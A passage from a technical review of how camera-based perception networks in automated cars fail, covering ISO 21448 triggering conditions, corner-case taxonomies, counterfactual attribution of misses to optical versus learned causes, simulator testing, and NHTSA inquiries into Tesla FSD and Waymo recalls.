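| Moon low over the road | Where else, light-source position | That it resembles an amber light |

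An analyst can make the checklist's entry on objects in "forbidden" locations precise by counting how often each object appears in each kind of scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues' table covers 80 object classes and 365 kinds of scene, or 29,200 pairs, and sorting them by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) would put the most unusual pairs first. But the detectors also missed more objects in the most typical scenes, which an analyst looking for deviations would check last.

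Objects that cause errors by their presence are harder to list. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs of different classes, and Rosenfeld and colleagues tried about a thousand positions for a typical pair of images. The guideword "as well as" gives the general test, which is to add an object to the scene, but a computer has to search for the combinations that cause errors in a particular network.

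Depictions, such as a poster of a person, show a limit of HAZOP. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. But a poster looks exactly as the advertiser intended, and posters are a normal part of a street. Applying the guideword "other than" to texture leads an analyst to the poster only if the analyst already expects a wall to look like a wall to the network, and then thinks of what people print on walls.

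## Triggering conditions and semantic taxonomies of perception hazards

A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian on a poster can cause a collision even though no part of it is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such cases. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what engineers specified or limits in how well the system performs. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty parts.

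### The causal model of ISO 21448

In the standard's model, a triggering condition in the scene activates a functional insufficiency in some part of the system. That part then produces a wrong output (an output insufficiency), which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the car. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was not in the network's training data. The table shows how the model applies to that case and to the low sun.

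| Step | Unseen stop sign | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A sign of the new design at a junction | The sun behind a person on the road |
| Functional insufficiency | The network does not recognise this design | The sensor cannot record the person against the sun |
| Source of the insufficiency | No similar signs in the training data | The sensor's limited brightness range |
| Output insufficiency | Sign missed or mislabelled | No box around the person |
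| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop | The car does not brake |

A wrong output does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for another one that also requires a stop, the car stops anyway. Engineers can address errors on the new sign by adding it to the training images, but handling the low sun requires another sensor or a lower speed.

Unlike a list of image properties, the model accounts for the network. The triggering condition describes the scene, while the functional insufficiency describes the system, including the network's weights. An engineer can therefore record that a sign is a triggering condition for one network but harmless for another that was trained on it.

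The model is less helpful for finding insufficiencies. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that the standard suggests searching the system's architecture for them but gives no concrete method. They include in the triggering condition for a missed object both the object itself and whatever contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. CV-HAZOP's entries on a light source in front of the camera and on an unusually oriented object would both qualify as triggering conditions, although neither describes the network.

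How long an error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a car can make up for one missed detection by braking harder afterwards, but not for a persistent miss. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If it can detect an obstacle 120 metres away, it can miss the obstacle for about 2.1 seconds and still stop in time. During a single missed frame at 30 frames per second, it travels one metre. An output that flickers when an object shifts by a pixel is therefore less dangerous than a network's failure to detect an overturned truck in every frame.

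Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply HAZOP guidewords to the car's behaviour. "No" gives a failure to brake, "less" gives too little braking, and "more" gives hard braking for no reason. This works well because engineers can specify how hard the car should brake. The guidewords identify the dangerous behaviour, but the analyst still has to trace that behaviour back to the network's error.

The standard also classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. A guideword session can move a scenario such as a lorry on its side from unknown to known. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must keep monitoring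 the system once it is on the road.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two older standards to AI components. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a lifecycle that runs from safety requirements through data and model development to testing and monitoring in use. Much of the new material concerns data. Developers must link each safety requirement for the AI system to requirements for the dataset, and analyse the dataset for gaps that could affect safety. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a framework for collecting, annotating, curating and maintaining data.

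For the stop sign, a requirement to recognise every sign that requires a stop would lead to a requirement that the dataset include images of every such design. An analyst could then compare the dataset with the official list of signs and find the missing one before a car encounters it. The 2026 paper lists HAZOP among the analysis methods suitable for AI models, and a written dataset requirement gives analysts a clear intention, so they can use HAZOP's guidewords to look for deviations from it.

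The same paper gives an example of a perception error that ISO 26262 alone can miss. Under that standard, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, its exposure (how often the situation arises) and its controllability (how easily people can avert harm). They label the lowest combinations "QM", which many take to mean that the part has no bearing on safety. In the example, a car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but its perception software mistakes a similar road alongside for the motorway. The hazard is rated QM because such situations are uncommon and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still calls for further assessment, since people could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it. The paper lists a learning problem as one possible cause.

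According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still not know how many stop signs the network is allowed to miss.

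### Corner-case levels

Breitenstein and colleagues sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be, in theory, to detect:

- **Pixel:** overexposure from a setting sun, dead pixels, or a leaf on the windscreen.
- **Domain:** a change of surroundings, such as heavy snow, or a trip from continental Europe to Great Britain.
- **Object:** a bear in a residential street, or a person with a walking frame.
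- **Scene:** a known object in an unusual place, such as a fallen tree on the road, or in unusual numbers, such as a demonstration.
- **Scenario:** a pattern over time, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

The examples are specific enough for a test team to stage. Most of what CV-HAZOP covers falls at the pixel level or among the weather examples at the domain level. The object and scene levels prompt an analyst to consider what things are and where they belong, which the optical parameters do not.

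The levels classify situations, so they don't cover failures that come from the network alone. A one-pixel shift leaves the situation unchanged, and no level would lead an analyst to ask whether the network had learned colour instead of shape. Some of the examples do mention training, such as a system trained only on city images and then used in the countryside, but those training sets are illustrative, and a test team would have to substitute its own.

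### Bosch's safety concerns

The engineers at Bosch started from the network instead. Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020, each either a direct cause of functional insufficiencies or a property that makes the network hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues revised the list to fourteen concerns in four groups in 2024:

| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Operating conditions too complex to specify fully; insufficient coverage of them; distribution shift over time |
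| Data and datasets | Test data leaking into development; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and use |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of design and training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and result; metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

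Six concerns are unchanged from 2020. The concern that the data may not represent the real world became four: coverage, biases, data mismatch and the limits of specification. The concerns about confidence and metrics became broader. Two concerns are new: the side effects of design choices, and the mismatch between intention and result. This mismatch includes the problem that two networks can perform equally well on their training objective yet have completely different weaknesses.

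This list covers learned failures much better than the corner-case levels do. Brittleness, for example, includes small shifts and misleading context. In one cited case, a network labels a monkey "person" once someone pastes a guitar over it. Abrecht and colleagues focus on problems and leave solutions for separate work, because one remedy can address several concerns.

Not every item fits their definition of a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency. For example, a common metric treats missing a pedestrian 500 metres from a car travelling at 30 km/h the same as missing one directly in front of it. The metric doesn't cause either miss, but it may lead engineers to choose the wrong network. The 2020 definition, which includes obstacles to assessment, fits this case better.

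The concerns are also too general to serve as test cases. "Insufficient coverage" applies to both the new stop sign and the overturned truck, but would not lead an analyst to either.

### A definition based on training data

Schmidt and colleagues object that most definitions of corner cases depend on examples and ignore what is in the training data. In their own definition, D is the set of training images with their labels, x is a new image and y is its label. The image is a corner case if

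P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types:

- Semantic corner case: P_D(y) ≈ 0, P_D(x_part) ≈ 0 and P_D(x) > 0
- Covariate corner case: P_D(x) ≈ 0 and P_D(y) > 0

Here x_part is the part of the image that shows the new object. Cityscapes contains no aeroplanes and no bad weather, so for a network trained on it, an aeroplane on an ordinary street is a semantic corner case and a familiar street in snow is a covariate corner case.

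The overturned truck fits neither type if y is the class of the object. Trucks are common, so P_D(y) is well above zero and the case is not semantic. The rest of the image is ordinary, so the case is not covariate either. Schmidt and colleagues say that semantic corner cases include unfamiliar variants of known classes, but their formula covers this one only if "overturned truck" counts as its own label.

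Hardly any new photograph exactly repeats an old one, so in practice P_D has to be an estimate of how many similar images the training set contains. Schmidt and colleagues measured similarity with a segmentation network's internal features. They averaged the features over all positions in each image and fitted a density model to these averages for the training images. A different network could give a different answer, so a definition meant to depend on data also depends on the choice of model.

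This method was very good at separating Cityscapes images from most other datasets. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The method scored 99.9 per cent on ACDC's bad-weather images and 99.8 per cent on Indian roads, but only 84.5 per cent on Cityscapes images with synthetic fog. The foggy images come from the same cameras and streets as the training images, so the higher scores on the other datasets may partly reflect a different camera or place.

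The group also tried averaging the per-pixel uncertainty from the networks U3HS and Prior2Former. The averages did worse than guessing in seven of ten tests. For Indian roads, U3HS had an AUROC of 9.5 per cent, meaning it usually assigned lower uncertainty to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. Both networks were built to find unknown objects in part of an image, and that ability did not carry over to changes in the whole scene.

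### Lost cargo in fog

Schmidt and colleagues combined the two types by adding synthetic fog to the Lost and Found images. The table shows, in percentages, how well each network identified obstacle pixels and how well the density method detected the fog.

| Measure | No fog | Light (0.005) | Medium (0.01) | Dense (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, AP (higher is better) | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
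| U3HS, FPR95 (lower is better) | 26.1 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| Prior2Former, AP | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Prior2Former, FPR95 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Fog detection, AUROC | – | 60.5 | 70.3 | 88.2 |

Prior2Former coped well, and its AP even rose slightly. U3HS produced many more false alarms as soon as there was any fog.

In a separate test on Cityscapes, the group found that light fog was hard to detect but harmed segmentation less than dense fog did. They suggest that undetected fog may be a less critical corner case. However, they tested only three fog levels, and the U3HS results on Lost and Found do not support the finding, because the model's false-alarm rate was highest in the lightest fog. The density method could barely distinguish that fog from clear air, so a car that relied on it to detect unfamiliar conditions could get no warning when it needed one.

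### Risk ratings for network limitations

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate five weaknesses that earlier work had identified: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. An implausible output might be a pedestrian floating in mid-air. For each weakness, they assess accidental hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and deliberate attacks by impact and feasibility.

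Poor generalisation and poor robustness were rated high risk for attacks, while the other three were rated medium or low. In one high-risk case, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. Abrecht and colleagues use a similar patch near a stop sign to illustrate a triggering condition, although ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Assessing accidents and attacks together avoids this gap, since the same network weakness may be involved in both.

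Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and do not draw on incident data. The ratings are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but don't show how often each weakness causes harm. The categories are also very broad. For example, "poor generalisation" covers unfamiliar cities, rare poses and unknown animals, which need different tests.

### The schemes compared

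The table places the main optical hazards and learned failures in each scheme. Many placements are interpretations, because the schemes do not cover every case explicitly.

| Case | Corner-case level | Safety concern, 2024 | Data-based type | Network limitation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Pixel | Brittleness, if the person is still visible | Covariate, if new to the data | Robustness |
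| Fog | Domain | Data mismatch, brittleness | Covariate, if new to the data | Generalisation, robustness |
| Colour used as a shortcut | None | Biases, mismatch of intention and result | Often none | Generalisation |
| One-pixel shift | None | Brittleness | None | Robustness |
| New city | Domain | Data mismatch | Covariate | Generalisation |
| Overturned truck | Object | Coverage, rare cases | Between the types | Generalisation |
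| Cow without a label | Object | Coverage, uncertainty estimates | Semantic | Generalisation |
| High confidence in a wrong label | None | Uncertainty estimates | None | Plausibility, in some cases |
| Tree lying on the road | Scene | Coverage, brittleness | Depends on the network | Generalisation |
| Pedestrian on a poster | None | Mismatch of intention and result | None, if posters are common | None clearly |

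Only the safety concerns have an entry in every row, partly because they are so broad. For the fallen tree, Schmidt and colleagues write that a known object in an odd place acts like an unknown one if the network is sensitive to location, and otherwise is not a corner case. Whether the tree is a corner case therefore depends on the network as well as the training data.

### Traffic jams, fog and white coaches

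Breitenstein and colleagues class a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly because it contains an unusual number of known objects. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. For such a system, an empty motorway would be the unusual case. A jam is still an anomaly for a car trained mostly on flowing traffic, so the label "anomaly" must be accompanied by a description of where the system is meant to drive and what data it was trained on. The entry "more vehicles than expected" in a guideword catalogue would need the same description.

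Training a network on fog does not make fog safe. Schmidt and colleagues state that a type of weather is no longer a corner case once it is in the training data, which is useful for deciding what data to collect next. Under ISO 21448, however, fog remains a triggering condition for as long as it causes the system to miss objects. In a simple model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly is e^(−βd), where d is the distance in metres and β describes the fog's density. At a β of 0.02 per metre, the share is 67 per cent from 20 metres away but only 5 per cent from 150 metres. Training does not change these figures. Further training on WildDash 2 reduced the harm from particles but did not eliminate it.

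Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on objects in strange poses and found that adding an image to the training set doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise similar ones.

A network can also fail on images that are common in its training data. Suppose 5 per cent of the coaches in the training set are white and the network has learned to classify white vehicles as lorries. It will misclassify a white coach, even though the data-based definition does not count this as a corner case. Abrecht and colleagues note that not every rare case is difficult. Rarity can suggest what to test, but only the network's output shows whether the case is a triggering condition.

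## Tracing a network's failure to a cause in the image

Suppose a car's log shows that its network missed a pedestrian in fog. The fog may not have caused the miss, since the network might have missed the same pedestrian in clear air. On the counterfactual account of causation, the fog caused the miss if the network would have detected the pedestrian without it, with everything else unchanged.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating association, intervention and counterfactual. An association compares miss rates in images that happen to be foggy or clear. An intervention changes the weather and nothing else. A counterfactual concerns how a single past event would have gone under other conditions, such as whether the network would have detected a particular pedestrian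 without the fog. The performance drops for each hazard on WildDash 2 are associations, because its foggy images also show different streets and people from its clear ones.

### Two questions about one miss

Blaming the fog leaves out the network, which might have coped after better training. An analyst therefore needs to answer two questions about a miss:

1. Would the same network have succeeded if the scene had been optically clean?
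2. Would a differently trained network have succeeded on this same image?

| Clean scene helps | Other training helps | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Optical | A person hidden by glare that saturates the sensor |
| No | Yes | Learned | An overturned truck in clear daylight |
| Yes | Yes | Joint | A pedestrian in light fog, missed by a network trained only on clear weather |
| No | No | Neither alone | An overturned truck in dense fog, where only both changes together would help |

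The last row also includes images with a wrong label in the test set, which count as errors however well the network does.

A "clean" image here is one taken in ordinary light and clear air by a camera in good order, with the objects left as they are. Under this definition, a network's failure on a car wrapped in a printed brick pattern counts as learned if other training would help. If the analyst's clean image also gives the car plain paint, a clean image would also help, and the failure counts as joint. Glare has no single clean alternative either, because moving the sun, adding cloud and shading the lens all remove it, but each gives a different picture of the person in the road.

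It helps to remove all the hazards from the image before testing them individually. If glare and a dirty windscreen are each enough to hide a person, removing only one leaves the person hidden, so starting with individual tests would wrongly rule out both as causes.

The second question, whether another network can get the same image right, is too easy to pass. A network that answers "pedestrian" for every image is right about the person hidden by glare. The other network must therefore also be right about the same scene without the person, and neither image may appear in its training data. If the glare makes the two images identical, no network can tell them apart, so none can pass. Otherwise, one success establishes a "yes", but a "no" is hard to prove because an eleventh network might succeed after ten have failed.

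### A worked example with fog

In a hypothetical test, engineers photograph 1,000 pedestrians twice from the same spots, once in fog and once in clear air. They test two versions of a network, one trained with foggy images and one without.

| Pedestrians missed | No foggy training images | Foggy training images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 20 | 20 |
| Fog | 300 | 80 |

The first version misses 280 more pedestrians in fog than in clear air. Removing the fog would prevent all 280 of these misses, and adding foggy training images would prevent 220. The fog therefore accounts for 100 per cent of the extra misses and the training gap for 79 per cent. These shares add up to 179 per cent because either change would prevent the same 220 misses.

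Starting from the best case avoids the double counting but leaves a remainder. Fog costs the better-trained version 60 misses, and the training gap costs nothing in clear air. The other 220 occur only when fog and the training gap coincide, so they belong to neither alone. One convention, the Shapley value, averages each cause's effect over the two orders in which the causes could be added:

- fog: (60 + 280) / 2 = 170
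- training gap: (0 + 220) / 2 = 110

These add up to 280, but they are a poor guide to repairs, since adding foggy images would prevent 220 misses and not 110.

The totals also don't fully determine the cause of each miss. Assume that neither change creates new misses. Of the 300, clear air fails to prevent 20 and retraining fails to prevent 80, but the 20 may or may not be among the 80:

| Cause | All 20 among the 80 | None of the 20 among the 80 |
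|---|---|---|
| Optical | 60 | 80 |
| Learned | 0 | 20 |
| Joint | 220 | 200 |
| Neither alone | 20 | 0 |

To find the true numbers, the engineers have to follow each pedestrian through all the tests instead of comparing miss rates.

### Changing one thing at a time in a simulator

Photographs of the same street scene with and without a hazard are rare, but a simulator can render both. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that varies an object's pose, surface, background and lighting, separately or together, and records a network's predictions. They used it to test ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

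Testing properties separately can miss failures. The network recognised an orange reliably at twice its normal size, but failed at that size in front of one sunlit mountain scene. An analyst who varied only the size or only the background would not have found this.

In another test, the network did worse on a coffee mug when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, and suspected that the network relied on it. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's answer stayed the same for every mixture at only 20.7 per cent of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. This is good evidence that the contents affect the answer. To show that the training photographs were responsible, the group would also have had to retrain the network on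 mugs without coffee.

To test whether the results held outside the simulator, the group rebuilt some scenes in a real room. For each object they chose five renderings that the network had got right and five it had got wrong. The network's results on the real photographs matched those in simulation 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. That is a concern for road scenes, which contain a lot of metal and glass.

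Other researchers re-render recorded drives, which keeps the real street. The method in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) estimates the distance of every pixel and projects the scene into a new camera position. It does not model how light travels, so a reflection on a car door would stay fixed to the door as if painted on. The method can approximate a small camera shift, typically less than four metres, but it cannot remove glare from a recording.

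Generative video models can change the weather in a scene, but they may change other things too. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), several models added light and then heavier rain to the same dry forest road. PAN kept the scene largely the same, while Cosmos also changed the scene's appearance in ways the rain did not clearly explain. If a detector missed a car in Cosmos's video, it would be unclear whether the rain was the cause.

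### Rules learned from failing images

Controlled rendering works best when the analyst already has a suspect. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, start from the failures instead. Their method, SEDE, has four steps:

1. It groups the photographs on which a network failed, using heatmaps of how much each internal unit contributed to the output. Similar heatmaps suggest a similar cause.
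2. For each group, a genetic algorithm varies the settings of a simulator and keeps the most promising ones. It collects varied images that resemble the group and make the network fail, then looks for a close neighbour of each on which the network succeeds.
3. A rule learner compares the settings of the failing and successful images. One example rule predicts failure when a head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, so that one eye is barely visible.
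4. The simulator produces new images that fit the rules, and engineers retrain the network on them.

The researchers tested SEDE on three networks for monitoring people inside a car. Two classified the direction of the head, and one located points on the face. Step 1 produced 31 groups, and the simulators could produce matching images for 27. The search found no failing images for one of these 27, possibly because the real cause was jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For 25 of the remaining 26, the network did significantly worse on images that fitted the rule than on random simulated ones.

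| Network | Random simulated images | Images that fit a rule | Real photographs, before retraining | After retraining with SEDE | After retraining with random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 44.3% |
| Head direction, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.0% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 77.4% |

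The last two columns compare equal numbers of added images, so SEDE's advantage came from which images it chose. Because retraining corrected some failures on real photographs, the original training must have contributed to those failures. The gains for head direction may not carry over to other drivers, since all 500 real test photographs showed the same person. Fahmy and colleagues did not test road scenes.

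SEDE can make a catalogue entry precise. CV-HAZOP's "more unusual orientation than expected" includes no number, whereas a SEDE rule gives a range of angles for one particular network. In ISO 21448 terms, the rule describes a triggering condition. But it can only use properties that can be set in the simulator. An analyst using guidewords is similarly limited by the list of parameters, but can add a missing property, such as jewellery, after noticing it.

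### Failing groups and the people who describe them

Without a simulator, engineers can search their test images for groups on which a network does badly. Researchers call such a group a slice. By the definition in *Domino* (2022), a network underperforms on a slice if

E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

Here ℓ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, S is 1 for images in the slice and 0 for the rest, and ε is the smallest gap that matters. If a network detects 60 per cent of stop signs in snow and 90 per cent of the others, snow counts as a slice for any ε below 0.3.

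The software outputs only a set of images, called a slice, so someone has to work out what the images share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer-science students to look at 20 images from each slice and describe where they thought an object-recognition network would fail. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the new images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the class as a whole.

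Of the 136 descriptions that could be tested, 51 per cent were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for slices from the Domino algorithm, 49 per cent for slices from the PlaneSpot algorithm, and 35 per cent for random collections of errors. Only Domino's rate was significantly higher than that of the random collections.

Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of the algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group. A network might detect 90 per cent of snowy stop signs, but a slice of 20 that it missed would still make snow look like the cause. The three students who saw each slice all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

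*VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to summarise an object detector's errors within each slice of the data. This may save work and pick up details that people overlook, but a convincing summary still needs testing on new images. Even a correct summary shows only that a feature is associated with the errors, not that it causes them. For example, snowy stop signs might be hard to detect because more of them stand on country roads, where they first appear far from the camera.

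### Causal Bayesian networks and fault trees

When conditions are correlated, engineers can choose the wrong repair. Gansch and colleagues show this with invented probabilities for a camera that detects objects in sun, rain and snow. Weather affects both scene brightness and the miss rate, so it confounds the relationship between them. Bright scenes have fewer misses mainly because they are usually sunny.

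They represent these relations in a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends on its direct causes. If w is the weather and b the brightness, two different miss rates follow:

- observed: P(miss | b) = Σ P(w | b) P(miss | w, b)
- after an intervention: P(miss | do(b)) = Σ P(w) P(miss | w, b)

Both sums run over the three kinds of weather. In the first, bright scenes have mostly sunny weather. In the second, someone sets the brightness and the weather keeps its usual mix. The group's tables give these rates:

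| Brightness | Observed miss rate | Miss rate after setting the brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High brightness appears to give the best results in the observed data, but it gives the worst results when an engineer sets the brightness. A filter that brightened the pictures raised the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, and a filter that shifted them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39 per cent.

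An ordinary fault tree could not represent this example, because it treats basic causes as independent and as either present or absent. In their main example, the group compare the two methods on a car with two sensors, again using invented numbers. Dense traffic impairs one sensor and hides more objects from the other. Comparing scenes with and without hidden objects suggests that keeping every object in view would cut the miss rate by a factor of 2.5. The causal calculation gives a factor of 2.0, because scenes with no hidden objects also tend to have less traffic.

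This example also shows why the effects of two conditions are not always additive. Dense traffic alone multiplies the miss rate by 8.1, and heavy occlusion alone multiplies it by 4.0. Together they multiply it by 32.1, because the car usually misses an object only when both sensors miss it.

The method depends on the diagram's arrows being correct, and the group prefer to draw them from expert knowledge. An expert who leaves out the weather will wrongly recommend the brightening filter. Every node describes the scene or the sensors' results, and the network's training is reflected only in the probabilities. Engineers can therefore use the method to ask whether the network would have failed on a clean scene, but not whether it would have failed with different training. They could add a node for foggy training images, but to fill in its probability table they would have to train networks with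 and without those images.

### Whether other networks fail on the same images

Two networks can have the same test accuracy and fail on different images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine a single network. Underspecification makes it harder to tell whether different training would have prevented a failure. If a network retrained with foggy images detects the pedestrian, the reason may be the new images or the new random starting weights. Engineers need to train several networks with the foggy images and several without, and compare how often each kind detects the pedestrian.

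There is a good reply to the worry that every network fails in its own way. Researchers measure how far two networks err on the same images with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of images, and κ is 0. If they agree on 87.4 per cent, κ is 0.7.

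Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found a κ of about 0.7 when they changed ResNet-18's starting weights, its training settings or even its architecture. All 13 networks classified the same 48.2 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly and the same 14.3 per cent incorrectly. If errors were independent and images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on less than 1 per cent and wrong on practically none. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that different convolutional networks share errors even more than different people do. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports that networks pretrained without labels also err on the same images as networks trained with labels.

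The pattern held when Meding and colleagues compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer and CLIP. At least 10 of the models were right on 46.0 per cent of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5 per cent. Differences between the models came from the other 42.5 per cent, where κ was often close to zero, so whether a network misses one of those images depends heavily on which network it is.

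A network's errors seem to depend more on its training data than on its design. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs generally shared fewer errors with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images than with a different network trained on the same photographs. The proposed explanation is that flexible networks learn the same shortcuts from the same data. An engineer testing for a learned cause should therefore change the training data, since another design trained on the same images may repeat the error.

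Shared errors make it more plausible that one catalogue can serve many networks. People can anticipate some of these errors. When Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one the networks always got right and one they always got wrong, people picked out the easier image 81.4 per cent of the time. But choosing between two extremes is much easier than thinking of a hard image unaided.

Even when all 11 models fail on the same image, the cause may not be optical. Most of them were trained on ImageNet or altered versions of it, so they could all fail because of a gap in that dataset, just as every network trained on European streets could fail to recognize an auto rickshaw.

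## Failures on the road, sorted by optical and learned cause

After a crash, nobody can photograph the same scene again without the glare, and outsiders can't retrain the manufacturer's network. They have to use what manufacturers and regulators publish to judge whether a clean scene or different training would have helped. As before, the answers determine whether a case is optical, learned or joint. If the software represented the road correctly and the car still did the wrong thing, the case is not a perception failure. Many cases can't be classified because the published evidence is too limited.

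The boundary between perception and decision-making can be drawn at the "world model", the term Molloy and McDermid (2022) use in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* for the system's internal description of its surroundings. The decision-making software has to treat this model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. Perception has failed if the model differs significantly from the real road. The model also has to cover the system's own condition, which matters for Tesla's crashes in glare.

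### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's FSD with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 there were nine. The notice for the next stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), added six recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect has changed too. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Now it is a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, which should detect when camera images become unreliable and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced this system when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned the driver immediately before the crash or not at all. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost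 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A missed vehicle and a missing warning may have different causes. Clear air or softer light would probably have prevented many of the misses, although NHTSA's notices describe no test of this. It is harder to tell whether other software could have detected the vehicle in the same light. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it noted Tesla's statement in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If that is true of the cameras already in the cars, usable light from the vehicle ahead reached the sensor and the older software failed to use it. If the glare saturated the sensor, no software could have detected the vehicle. The misses therefore probably had either an optical cause or both optical and learned causes, and this may vary from one miss to another.

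In glare, the image did contain the information needed for a warning, because a saturated patch is easy to find. Thin fog is harder to detect. In Molloy and McDermid's terms, the system had a wrong model of its own condition. NHTSA's notices don't make clear whether a trained network or a hand-written rule produces the warning, so the failure to warn may not be a learned one either. An analyst using the prompt "more light" would find the glare but not the missing warning.

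Tesla told NHTSA that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. By Tesla's analysis, the update would not have changed the other six. Radar might have made a difference in those crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The report adds that this is NHTSA's last stage before it closes an investigation or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in October 2026, describes the inquiry as still under way.

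### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls are more informative because a manufacturer has to describe each defect to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. Waymo owns its cars and usually carries out recalls by updating their software. In all six reports used here, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported", so the test's outcomes depend on how the company described each defect. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so "the same image" in the test must mean everything the sensors received.

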